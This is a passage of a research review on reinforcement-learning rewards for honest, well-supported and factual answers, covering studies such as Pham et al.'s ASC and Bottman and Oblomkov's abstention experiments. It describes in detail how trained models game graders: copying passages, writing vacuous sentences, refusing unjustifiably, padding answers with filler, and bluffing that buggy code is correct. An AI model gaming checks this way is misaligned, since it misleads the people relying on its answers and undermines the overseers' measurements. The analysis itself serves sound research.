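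Sahoo then gave all three models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and academic knowledge. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.097 and an accuracy of 55.6%, compared with 0.099 and 53.9% for the trivia model and 0.103 and 54.9% for the sycophantic one. The 0.006 difference in ECE between the sycophantic and untrained models could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment didn't show the "collapse" in the paper's title.

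Sahoo also fitted a correction to each model's probabilities on 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 800. The ECE fell to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.037 for the trivia model, and Sahoo interprets the remaining gap as a lasting effect of the reward. But the ECE of the untrained model, which never had the reward, fell only to 0.060, so after correction it was less well calibrated than the sycophantic model.

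The experiment may have been too mild to show an effect. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suspects that the model's earlier training made it resistant. The measurement is also a poor match for an honesty specification. Sahoo measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D, while the reward favored confident words. A model could learn to sound certain without changing those probabilities.

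### Training with a grader that makes mistakes

A model trained with a grader that makes mistakes should in theory learn to state the chance that the grader will accept its answer, not the chance that the answer is right. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of the same model under graders with different known error rates, then check each copy's confidence numbers against reliable verdicts. None of the experiments above did this. Sahoo's comes closest, since it rewarded wrong answers as if they were right, but it didn't train or measure a confidence number.

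The other researchers mostly tried to avoid grading errors. Damani and colleagues found that such errors could make training on math unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. Tan and colleagues removed multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions from DeepMath, partly because the question and the reference answer were often in different formats.

Grading errors remained possible on HotpotQA. One question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". Damani's RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. An exact-match grader marks this wrong, though many readers would call it right or nearly right. If many answers are like this one, a model trained on those grades will learn to state confidence lower than its true accuracy.

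The ECE of 0.03 can't reveal such a problem, because the same kind of exact-match program graded the answers in both training and testing. It shows that the model predicted the program's grades well. On CommonsenseQA, where a language model graded the answers instead, RLCR's confidence was much too low, as one would expect after training with a harsh grader. But a language model also graded the answers on SimpleQA, where RLCR's confidence was much too high, so the change of grader can't explain both results.

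## Training experiments that reward sentences supported by a source

Developers can reward sentences that a source supports using only the source texts, since the grader compares the answer with those. They don't need questions with known answers, as they would to reward a confidence number. This suits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages for a question and the model answers from them.

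### From entailment checker to reward

The grader splits the answer into sentences, and an entailment checker estimates the probability that the passages support each one. A sentence counts as supported if that probability reaches a threshold, and the reward is the share of supported sentences. With a threshold of 50%, an answer whose four sentences get 97%, 88%, 62% and 31% has a reward of 0.75. GRPO then reinforces answers with above-average rewards.

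This reward doesn't depend on whether the sentences answer the question, how many there are, or whether the model wrote them itself.

*Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, a survey by Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), reports that about 30% of summaries had unfaithful content, even with the best models of the time, so researchers had good reason to try to raise entailment scores. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes summarization studies from 2022 and 2023 which found that higher scores often came from copying the document, and that an entailment reward could make summaries more consistent but less informative. The paper's own experiments show how this happens in RAG.

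### Why copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues call a sentence "copied" if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and "authored" otherwise.

Copied sentences pass the checker more often than sentences the model writes itself. Before training, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself on ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, and 4.2% of those it copied. Human annotations show a similar gap. In RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers, annotators marked errors in 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves and 1.9% of those they copied.

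The effect on the reward takes two lines of algebra. Suppose an answer has n sentences, n_c copied and n_a authored, and the checker accepts a share s_c of the copied ones and s_a of the authored ones. With ρ = n_c/n for the share of copied sentences, the reward is

R = (n_c s_c + n_a s_a)/n = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

The reward is linear in ρ, the share of sentences that are copied, and it increases with ρ whenever copied sentences pass more often than the model's own. If the model's own sentences pass at a rate of s_a = 0.80 and copied ones at s_c = 0.95, a model that copies a fifth of its sentences earns 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.83. If it copies four fifths, it earns 0.92, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

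The reward favors copying even without training. When Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and picked the one with the highest reward, the share of copied text rose for every model and dataset they tried. Even among sentences that count as authored, the checker accepted more of those that closely followed the source's wording. It accepted 91.4% of the third most similar to the nearest sentence in the passages, and 74.8% of the least similar third.

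### What the models learned

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise the share of supported sentences in its answers, using Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B as the checker. The table shows the results on ASQA. Copied text is the share of an answer's words that lie in five-word matches with the passages. Exact match is the share of the reference's short answers that appear in the model's answer. Vacuous sentences are those the checker accepts even when given only the question, and they are shown as a share of supported authored sentences.

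| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

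Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum. The model copied almost twice as much, and 81% of its answers no longer contained any sentences the model had written itself.

Copying can't explain the whole rise. At the untrained model's acceptance rates, an answer made entirely of copied sentences would earn about 0.958, but the reward reached 0.989 in training. The model must also have learned to stick to sentences that were unusually likely to be accepted, which is easier in an answer of 14 words than in one of 74.

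Is this gaming? Quoting a source isn't dishonest, and Pham and colleagues say themselves that a plain support reward suits applications that want quotations. But their prompt asked for a complete answer in the model's own words, and the grader checked neither requirement. Exact match also fell by about two fifths, so the reader learned less. (The answers shrank by four fifths, though, so each word carried more of the reference answers than before. A reader in a hurry might not mind.)

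The result for Llama-3.1-8B is much clearer. Trained with the same reward, the model almost stopped copying and settled on a template. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released.", and its answers averaged under eight words. The reward rose from 87.3% to 99.8%, while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. These are vacuous claims like those in the first section, but nobody wrote them by hand or gave the model examples to imitate.

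### Penalties that moved the problem

The plain GRPO runs left out the KL penalty, which GRPO usually includes to keep a model from drifting too far from its starting point. With that penalty at a common strength, Qwen3.5-9B copied no more than before training, but its answers became shorter, more of its sentences were vacuous, and it refused more than twice as many questions.

Pham and colleagues tested a copy penalty, which acts directly on the formula above. They kept the KL penalty and also subtracted λ times the share of copied text from the reward. They set λ to the gap s_c − s_a, measured on the training questions, so that a copied sentence would on average earn no more than an authored one. For Qwen3.5-9B, λ was 0.071. Copied text fell to 11.8%, and the model began to refuse 64.5% of the questions, usually by saying that the passages didn't contain the answer.

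The checker must have accepted most of the refusals as supported by the passages, because the average reward was 92% and could not have been much above a third if it had rejected them all. It apparently also accepted many of them as supported by the question alone, since the vacuous share and the refusal rate are nearly the same on all five test datasets. Some of the refusals were justified, but across the four models in the study, a language-model judge classified 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty as responses to questions that the passages at least partly answered.

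A checker that accepts a copied sentence has applied its requirement correctly, because the specification did not require the model to use its own words. In the terms of the first section, this is a missing requirement. The copy penalty supplied it, but also pushed the model towards false statements about what the passages contain. A checker that accepts those has misapplied the requirement it was given.

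Models also differed in how they gamed the reward. Under the KL penalty, the two Qwen models mostly refused more, while the two Llama models copied more. Pham and colleagues argue that changing the penalty's strength would not solve the problem, because a stronger penalty reduces both the gaming and the gain in reward. This follows from the mathematics of the penalty, but they tested only one nonzero strength.

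DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers, also increased copying. To test whether the model was learning to copy from differences within the pairs, the researchers built a set in which the two answers copied almost equally and had nearly the same number of sentences. Copied text still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%, so a preference for better-supported answers was enough to make the model copy more of the passages' wording.

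### Crediting only what the model writes

The remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes which sentences earn credit and what GRPO compares. Each sentence goes through three tests:

1. **Copying.** A copied sentence, by the definition above, earns 0.
2. **Vacuity.** A sentence that the checker accepts from the question alone earns 0. "A song was released." fails this test when the question is about a song.
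3. **Support.** The checker reads the passages and returns a probability p. At or below 50%, the sentence earns 0. Above 50%, it earns 1 − ln p/ln 0.5.

The formula in the support test gives 0 when the checker is 50% sure, 0.58 at 75%, 0.85 at 90% and 1 at 100%. A sentence that barely passes therefore earns much less than one the checker is sure about.

GRPO would normally add up or average these credits and compare whole answers. Pham and colleagues found that this gives the model very little information about individual sentences. They applied the ordinary support reward to samples from the untrained models and calculated how GRPO would change the probability of each sentence. It would raise the probability of 72.0% of copied sentences, 75.5% of sentences that were authored, supported and not vacuous, and even 58.8% of vacuous sentences. These percentages exclude sentences whose probability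 would not change.

For example, one answer might have three supported sentences, one of them copied, for a reward of 1. Another might have two good sentences of its own and one that the passages don't support, for a reward of 2/3. In a group of these two answers, GRPO gives every word of the first an advantage of +1 and every word of the second −1, so training makes the copied sentence more likely and the two good sentences in the second answer less likely.

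ASC instead pools the sentences of all the answers in the group and computes

advantage = (credit − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the credits in the pool. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) Suppose that the four good sentences in the example earn full credit and the copied and unsupported ones earn nothing. Then μ = 0.67 and σ = 0.47. All four good sentences get +0.71, whichever answer they are in, and the other two get −1.41.

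A sentence that fails any test therefore has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit. If all eight answers are refusals and earn nothing, every advantage is zero, so refusing gains nothing in that case either.

### Results under graders not used in training

Pham and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, then tested the models on those two datasets and three others not used in training. The table gives averages over the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. Errors are authored sentences judged unsupported by Gemma-4-31B, which is from a different model family than the checker. The sentence reward compares sentences as ASC does, but it gives 1 for any supported sentence and has no tests for copying or vacuity.

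| Training | Errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied text | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| KL and copy penalties | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty produces by far the lowest error rate because the resulting output contains almost no claims, so the error rate should be read alongside the count of supported sentences.

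Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, ASC lowered the error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. MiniCheck-Flan-T5, which is related to the training checker, accepted a larger share of authored sentences after ASC training in all 20 cases. AlignScore, which is less closely related, did so in 19.

The absolute error rates are not very reliable. The judge's probabilities were so extreme that Pham and colleagues counted a sentence as an error only when its probability of support was below about 3.5 in ten billion, a cutoff they fitted to human labels. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, this rule rejects 3.4% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B writes after ASC training, while MiniCheck-Flan-T5 rejects 21.2% of them.

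Human annotators also found fewer unsupported sentences after ASC training. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they labelled one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before the training and one from after it, without knowing which model had written which. They judged 33.2% of the earlier sentences and 24.8% of the later ones unsupported (p = 0.01), a reduction of a quarter. The automatic judge's labels gave a 38% reduction for the same model and dataset, so they probably overstate the improvement somewhat.

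It is less clear whether ASC gives readers better answers. When two language-model judges compared whole answers, ASC's win rates against the untrained models were 51.0% and 49.1%, counting ties as half a win. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. The plain support reward with a KL penalty had a win rate of only about 43% against the untrained models under both judges, so ASC at least avoids that decline in quality.

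ASC's lead over the much simpler sentence reward is also narrow. The judges preferred ASC's answers only 51.5% and 51.1% of the time. The sentence reward's main fault was that models trained with it copied more than the untrained models, by 3.8 percentage points at the median. That counts as gaming under the study's 3-point limit, but wouldn't under a 5-point limit.

Removing one test at a time from ASC on Qwen3.5-9B gives better evidence that the tests have an effect. Without the copying test, copied text rose from 22.2% to 33.3%. Without the vacuity test, the share of vacuous sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, doubled. Each variant was trained only once.

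### What a model could still exploit

The copying test only matches strings, so it counts a lightly paraphrased sentence as authored. In these experiments, models did not learn to exploit this, for example by changing every fifth word. After ASC training, 9.2% of authored sentences were just below the limit for copying, compared with 11.3% before, and close paraphrases became rarer in 17 of the 20 cases. Longer training or a larger model might give a different result.

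Relevance is easier to game, because a sentence can pass all three tests without helping to answer the question. One of the paper's examples asks for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. After ASC training, Qwen3.5-4B explains which winnings the state taxes and how much the federal government withholds, then adds a sentence about choosing between a cash payout and 30 annual payments. The passage supports that sentence and the wording is the model's own, but it has nothing to do with the tax rate. The averages suggest the same problem. Answers after ASC training contain many more supported authored sentences, but on the three datasets with reference answers they cover only 46.8% of the key points, compared with 45.0% before. Some of the new sentences replaced copied ones, and some must have added things that the reference answers leave out.

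The credit for a sentence depends only on that sentence, the question and the passages, so a model could earn credit twice by making the same point in two ways. A filter for repeated claims, such as the one in Core, would prevent this, but it would have to run during training.

The treatment of refusals matters most for an honesty specification. The prompt told the models to say so when the passages lacked the answer, but ASC gives no credit for such refusals. The untrained models refused 575 times, and the judge agreed in 85% of those cases that the passages didn't answer the question. After ASC training, the models answered most of these questions. The judge chose the new answer over the original refusal in only 32% of comparisons. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding a separate reward for justified refusals.

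### Support rewards combined with rewards for right answers

None of the rewards described so far depended on whether the answer was correct. Adding a reward for correctness greatly reduces the advantage of a reply like "A film was made." Two other studies that added one report that sentences were better supported by their sources, with no loss of accuracy.

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several documents. The model had to write a plan, list the documents it would use, reason from them and answer. A program rewarded the format, the choice of documents and the final answer, and a language-model judge scored whether the reasoning followed the plan and the documents supported it. On MuSiQue, the hardest of three datasets, exact match rose from 35.8% to 53.1%, and the share of answers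 that the judge rated faithful rose from 58.5% to 83.9%. Without the judge's part of the reward, the figures were 51.5% and 82.0%, so including it raised both by less than two percentage points.

The same judge scored the answers in training and in testing, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would score well in both. Liu and colleagues had people repeat the judge's checks on 500 answers from the trained model. People rejected about 5% of what the judge had passed, so there is little sign that the model exploited its mistakes on a large scale. This comparison can't detect copied or vacuous reasoning, because people would pass it too.

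Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, looked for gaming directly. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, searches medical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts. It then writes a summary of the evidence with a citation for each claim, and picks an answer, usually from multiple choices. An entailment checker scores each claim against the texts it cites, and the best of those scores counts. The reward is

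R = A × G + 0.2V + 0.5F − 0.1T/8,

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, V is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and T is the number of searches, up to 8. If every claim scores above 0.7, F is the average score and the gate G is 1. If even one claim falls short, F is −0.5 and G is 0, so the right answer earns nothing.

Suppose the model searches three times, finds relevant text each time, answers correctly and writes three claims that score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. Its reward is 1.59. If the last claim scores 0.50 instead, the reward falls to −0.09. Deleting that claim raises the reward to 1.60, slightly more than for three good claims, so the model can increase its reward by saying less.

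The term for right answers doesn't prevent this, because the answer is separate from the summary. A model could pick the right option from memory and back it up with one or two trivial, well-cited claims. (Whether a cited text played any part in the answer is a question for a later section.)

The results don't suggest that it did. Chen and colleagues compared the model with a copy trained for right answers without the reward for support. Accuracy was about the same, at 75.1% and 74.6%. GPT-5.5, which played no part in training, found that 4.7% of claims had no citation or had citations that didn't support them when the model was trained with the support reward, compared with 31.8% without it. Two physicians who checked 300 claims found 5.2% and 29.9%. The physicians' sample was meant to contain extra unsupported claims, so it is odd that their figures match the overall rates so closely, but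 a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

Chen and colleagues then tested for three kinds of gaming:

- **Searching for the answer.** A model could put its intended answer into the search query, so that the search returns text that agrees with it. The average similarity between queries and answers was 0.41, compared with 0.38 before reinforcement learning.
- **Vagueness.** The model mentioned 2.3 specific medical terms per sentence, compared with 2.1 for the copy without the support reward.
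- **Copying.** The overlap in wording between its sentences and the evidence was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 before reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model wasn't gaming the checker. Their tests are considerably weaker than those of Pham and colleagues, who trained models on the unprotected reward to see what gaming looks like. Pham and colleagues then counted copied, vacuous and refusing answers separately for four models on five datasets, while Chen and colleagues report three averages for one model. An average overlap of 0.34 could mean that the model borrowed moderately everywhere, or that it copied a minority of sentences word for word and wrote many original ones.

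Their comparison also makes the copying look smaller. The effect of the support reward is better isolated by comparing the two models that went through reinforcement learning, one with the reward and one without. The overlap was 0.26 for the model without it, so the reward raised the overlap by about 30%. Some of that rise is surely welcome, since a model that uses its evidence will share more words with it.

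Counting medical terms doesn't catch vacuous claims either. "Metformin is a drug for type 2 diabetes" contains two such terms, and nearly any diabetes guideline supports it, but it doesn't help a clinician choose between treatments.

A measure that Chen and colleagues didn't present as a test for gaming gives better support for their conclusion. For 800 questions, physicians listed the claims that a good summary of the evidence should contain. The overlap between these and the model's claims, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 82.6 with the support reward and 58.7 without it. Leaving out important claims lowers this score, and so does adding trivial ones, so neither can have been widespread. Copying wouldn't lower the score, because a copied claim matches the physicians' list as well as a rephrased one.

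The result also depends on how much weight support gets in the reward. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight of F from 0.5 to 1.0, the overlap with the physicians' claims rose further, to 86.2, but accuracy fell by about a point. They also noted that the model had started to hedge. Their published test for vagueness compares models at the lower weight, where they had seen no hedging.

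## Training experiments that reward true claims in long answers

When a model writes a long answer from memory, the grader has no supplied passages to check the answer against and usually looks up each claim instead, as in decompose-and-verify scoring. Developers can then reward the share of claims that are true, the number of true claims, or a mixture of the two.

### How one answer can score higher without getting better

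Suppose a model answers "Who was Marie Curie?" with ten claims. Five are famous facts it is certain of, such as her two Nobel Prizes. The other five are details about her studies and family. Each detail has an 80% chance of being right, and four turn out to be right. The model could leave out the details, add ten true statements about radioactivity, or do both.

| Answer | Claims | True claims | Share true |
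|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Details left out | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Radioactivity added | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Details left out, radioactivity added | 15 | 15 | 100% |

Leaving out the details makes the share of true claims perfect, but the reader loses four true facts to avoid one false one. The expected share of true claims is the average of their chances of being true, so any claim less certain than the average lowers it. If the rest of an answer is 99% certain, dropping a claim that is 95% certain raises the expected share, and so does making that claim vaguer.

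Rewarding the number of true claims removes a model's incentive to say less, but in an answer about Curie, a fact about radioactivity gets the same reward as a fact about Curie. Core's filter for trivial and repeated claims wouldn't by itself stop a model from adding off-topic facts.

### Rewards that made answers shorter

Under the strictest reward, an answer earns credit only if every claim in it is true. The original answer about Curie has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of earning credit, and the answer without the details is certain to earn it.

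Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models with a reward for true claims in long answers and a small penalty for answers with little information. On biography questions, the share of true claims in Qwen3-4B's answers rose from 29% to 76%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The share of answers without a false claim rose from 5% to 44%, but this overstates the model's accuracy because an answer with no claims counted as correct and the trained model refused about 30% of these questions. The researchers tried three ways to keep the number of claims from falling and report that each had drawbacks.

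### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to block both shortcuts at once. With F true claims out of T, their reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise.

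They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers to 3,000 questions, then trained it with GRPO on 4,000 more. VeriScore counted the claims. The untrained model judged relevance and was instructed to ignore factual accuracy and length. In the final tests, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

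| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | True claims | Other claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
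| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers less detailed than the untrained model's. One reason may be that the reward adds 1 to the number of claims in the denominator. A single true claim earns 0.5 and fifty true claims earn 0.98, so the reward favors longer lists of true claims to some extent. But GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers, and Chen and colleagues think that some of the facts in the trained model's answers were irrelevant.

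Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of true claims, but the model had inflated both figures with true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed facts about immigration law.

The detail term may not explain the whole difference. At a weight of 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 true claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the better precision adds about 0.04. A model trained on precision alone would also have received a higher reward for writing those answers, so perhaps its training didn't find them. It's hard to tell from one result per reward.

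The relevance term helps by penalizing padding. Suppose the judge prefers the original answer about Curie to the untrained model's answer, but doesn't prefer a version with ten added claims about radioactivity. Without a detail term, the original scores 0.92 and the padded version 0.90. With a detail weight of 0.01, they score 0.94 and 0.93. At 0.1, the padded version wins by 1.20 to 1.15, because the extra claims now add more to the reward than losing the judge's preference takes away. The win rates in the table show the same pattern and fall below 50% at the higher detail weight.

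The protection is weak even without the detail term. If the model adds the statements about radioactivity and drops the five uncertain details, it scores 0.94 from precision alone, which is more than the original answer scores with the judge's approval.

Rewarding a model for making more claims doesn't always make its answers worse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with FActScore as the reward, and it won 29.6% of comparisons with the starting model on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. When the reward also included the number of claims, the trained model won 70.3%. A model that has been leaving out relevant facts can raise its count by stating them.

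### A reproduction of five methods

In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reported training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with this method, which it calls FactGRPO, and with each of four others. Two of the others, FLAME and FactAlign, learn from answers collected in advance and scored for accuracy. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, use reinforcement learning on short questions with known answers and give credit for abstaining.

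The researchers tested all five on biographies, on Alpaca-Fact (a set of factual requests) and on two sets of short questions. They scored the long answers with VeriScore, then again after a language model had filtered out irrelevant claims. The table shows precision in percent before and after filtering.

| Method | Biographies | Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 → 28.3 | 61.8 → 49.1 |
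| FLAME | 33.8 → 29.4 | 62.1 → 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 → 28.4 | 59.8 → 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 → 23.7 | 58.2 → 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 → 30.1 | 62.4 → 47.1 |
| FAITH | 37.4 → 37.2 | 10.1 → 9.7 |

Filtering drops the untrained model from second place to fifth on biographies, and FactGRPO from first to joint fourth on Alpaca-Fact. Most of the score gaps behind these rankings are small enough to be chance. FAITH keeps its lead on biographies because it typically answers in a few words, averaging 0.4 true claims. The only other significant gain over the untrained model is FactGRPO's on biographies. It gains 0.017 on a filtered score that combines precision with the number of true claims, but this gain is no longer significant if full marks require 23 claims instead of 20.

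The filter often removes relevant claims. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and among the claims on which they agreed with each other, they judged 99% of the kept claims relevant but only 55% of the removed claims irrelevant. The drops in the table therefore overstate how much of the text was irrelevant.

The study calls a true but irrelevant claim "filler". For every method except FAITH, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained filler, or about two fifths. FAITH had only one. A biography needed only one filler claim to be counted, so these results don't show that two fifths of the claims were filler or that two fifths of the answers missed the point.

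The researchers interpret FactGRPO's filler as reward hacking, since answers with more filler earned higher rewards. This shows that the reward can be gamed, but their figures provide little evidence that training made the model add filler. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the bottom of the range. The filter removed an average of 1.1 true claims from each of these biographies, compared with 1.4 from each of the untrained model's. FactGRPO lost more claims than the untrained model only on Alpaca-Fact, where it lost 4.4 compared with 4.0.

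The researchers scored every method's answers with every method's reward to find out what the rewards favor. FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers highest, but only because all the others failed its format check. The researchers conclude that answers earn reward for length, format or brevity rather than factuality.

The criticism that FAITH shortens answers needs correcting, because the study's appendix shows that the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 during supervised training on short answers, before FAITH's reward was applied. It stayed at 3 afterwards. The stage that applied the reward or preferences generally changed long-answer precision by less than three points, so these runs put too little pressure on the models to show how the rewards would affect them.

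That also limits what the study can show about Chen's results. Its FactGRPO run had 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number, and trained only a small set of added weights. Including the relevance term made no measurable difference, but it might have with longer training.

### Whether a relevance judge solves the problem

Chen's best results suggest rewarding precision and relevance together while giving little weight to detail. But a model can learn to exploit the relevance judge too. GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, also preferred the trained model's answers, so the model probably didn't just learn the quirks of the small judge used in training. Both judges could still share a weakness, and no people checked the answers.

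Li and colleagues' results show how such a weakness could appear. When they rewarded a model's factual content only for making true claims, its precision on LongFact was 79.3%, but a judge preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 36.8% of the time. Another version, whose factual content was rewarded only through a checklist of verified facts, won 95.0% of comparisons with a precision of 67.2%, slightly worse than the untrained model's. Both rewards also included small terms for style, length and format. A model can evidently win most comparisons with answers that are fuller but no more accurate.

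None of these studies trained a model on the relevance term alone to see what the model would exploit. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the combined reward on other models. They replaced precision with the all-or-nothing reward from their earlier work and kept Chen's detail and relevance terms, each at a weight of 0.1. They compared this with rewards based on a checklist, written for each question, of the points a good answer should cover. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on FACTS Grounding, where the questions come with a document.

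| Reward | Answers with full support | Checklist score | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| Support | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 71% | 55% | 8.9 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |
| Checklist | 25% | 85% | 28.4 |

The detail and relevance terms brought the number of claims almost back to where it started, but the answers still covered fewer of the important points than before training. With another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, these terms didn't even restore the length. The number of claims fell from about 18 to under 8, and the checklist score from 62% to 32%. (The paper's main table and its appendix appear to swap this model's results for the support reward and the combined one, but both rewards made answers much thinner.)

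A checklist works better because it specifies which facts are worth including, though rewarding only the checklist score made unsupported claims far more common. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the checklist because the same kind of judge scored it in training and in testing. Language models also wrote the checklists, so training on them doesn't reward including points that those models missed.

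Questions that the model can't answer are the hardest case for Chen's reward. In the reproduction study's first run, which left out the relevance term, a model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez said that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. That answer's precision term was 0.93. A plain "I don't know" contains no claims, so its precision and detail terms are both zero. The relevance term could add 0.1, but only if a judge told to ignore accuracy preferred it to the untrained model's answer. For "I don't know" to score higher, the weight on relevance would have to be more than nine times as large, and the judge's preferences would then count for about as much as the truth of the claims.

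## Training experiments that pay for abstaining, hedging and unverifiable verdicts

A developer who wants a model to admit when it can't answer a question can reward it for writing "I don't know". A grader that sees only the response can't check whether the model could have answered correctly, so the reward has to be unconditional. A claim that a program is correct has the same problem, because tests can reveal bugs but can't rule them out.

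In both cases, the model chooses between a response that gets a guaranteed reward b and an attempt that gets a reward r only if it passes a check. If attempts pass at rate p, their average reward is pr. Training should therefore favor attempts when pr/b is above 1 and the guaranteed reward when it is below 1.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.80 for "I don't know", which amounts to a confidence target of 80%. If a model is right 70% of the time, its expected reward for attempting an answer is 0.70, or 0.875 times the reward for "I don't know". If four of its eight answers to a question are "I don't know", the expected average reward is 0.75. Each "I don't know" is 0.05 above that average and each attempt is, on average, 0.05 below it, so GRPO makes attempts rarer and they tend to disappear.

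A model with an 80% accuracy target should abstain on every question if it has a 70% chance of getting each one right. If the 70% is instead an average over questions it nearly always gets right and others it mostly gets wrong, it should keep answering the easy ones. The experiments test whether training teaches it to do this.

### A code task, a logic task and school math

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested whether the ratio predicts how training ends. In their code task, the model sees a short Python function and its specification. Half of the functions are correct and half have one planted bug. Answering CORRECT earns b whether or not it is true. Answering BUGGY earns r if the model also gives an input on which the function really fails. The researchers call it a bluff when the model answers CORRECT for a buggy function. (They had hidden tests that would have caught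 every planted bug, but left them out of the reward so that each bug stands in for one that real tests miss.)

In the logic task, the model decides whether a goal follows from a set of facts and if-then rules written in the language Datalog. Answering DERIVABLE earns b even without a valid proof, while answering UNDERIVABLE earns r only if the model also correctly lists everything that does follow. In the math task, which uses grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, answering "I don't know" earns the guaranteed reward.

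Bottman and Oblomkov measure honesty as the share of buggy functions the model calls buggy, or of underivable goals it calls underivable. For math, they use the share of problems the model attempts, which is an odd measure of honesty because a model can attempt problems it can't solve. They say a run survives if honesty is at least 60% at the last evaluation and collapses if it is at most 20%.

### Attempts that improve before they disappear

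The researchers measured p before training and ran experiments with pr/b above and below 1, across seven combinations of task and starting model. No run with a ratio above 1 had collapsed by the end. At 0.80, close to the example above, honesty fell to 1% or less on both code models and on Datalog. In a Datalog run at 0.90, honesty had dropped to 49% and was still falling when the run stopped.

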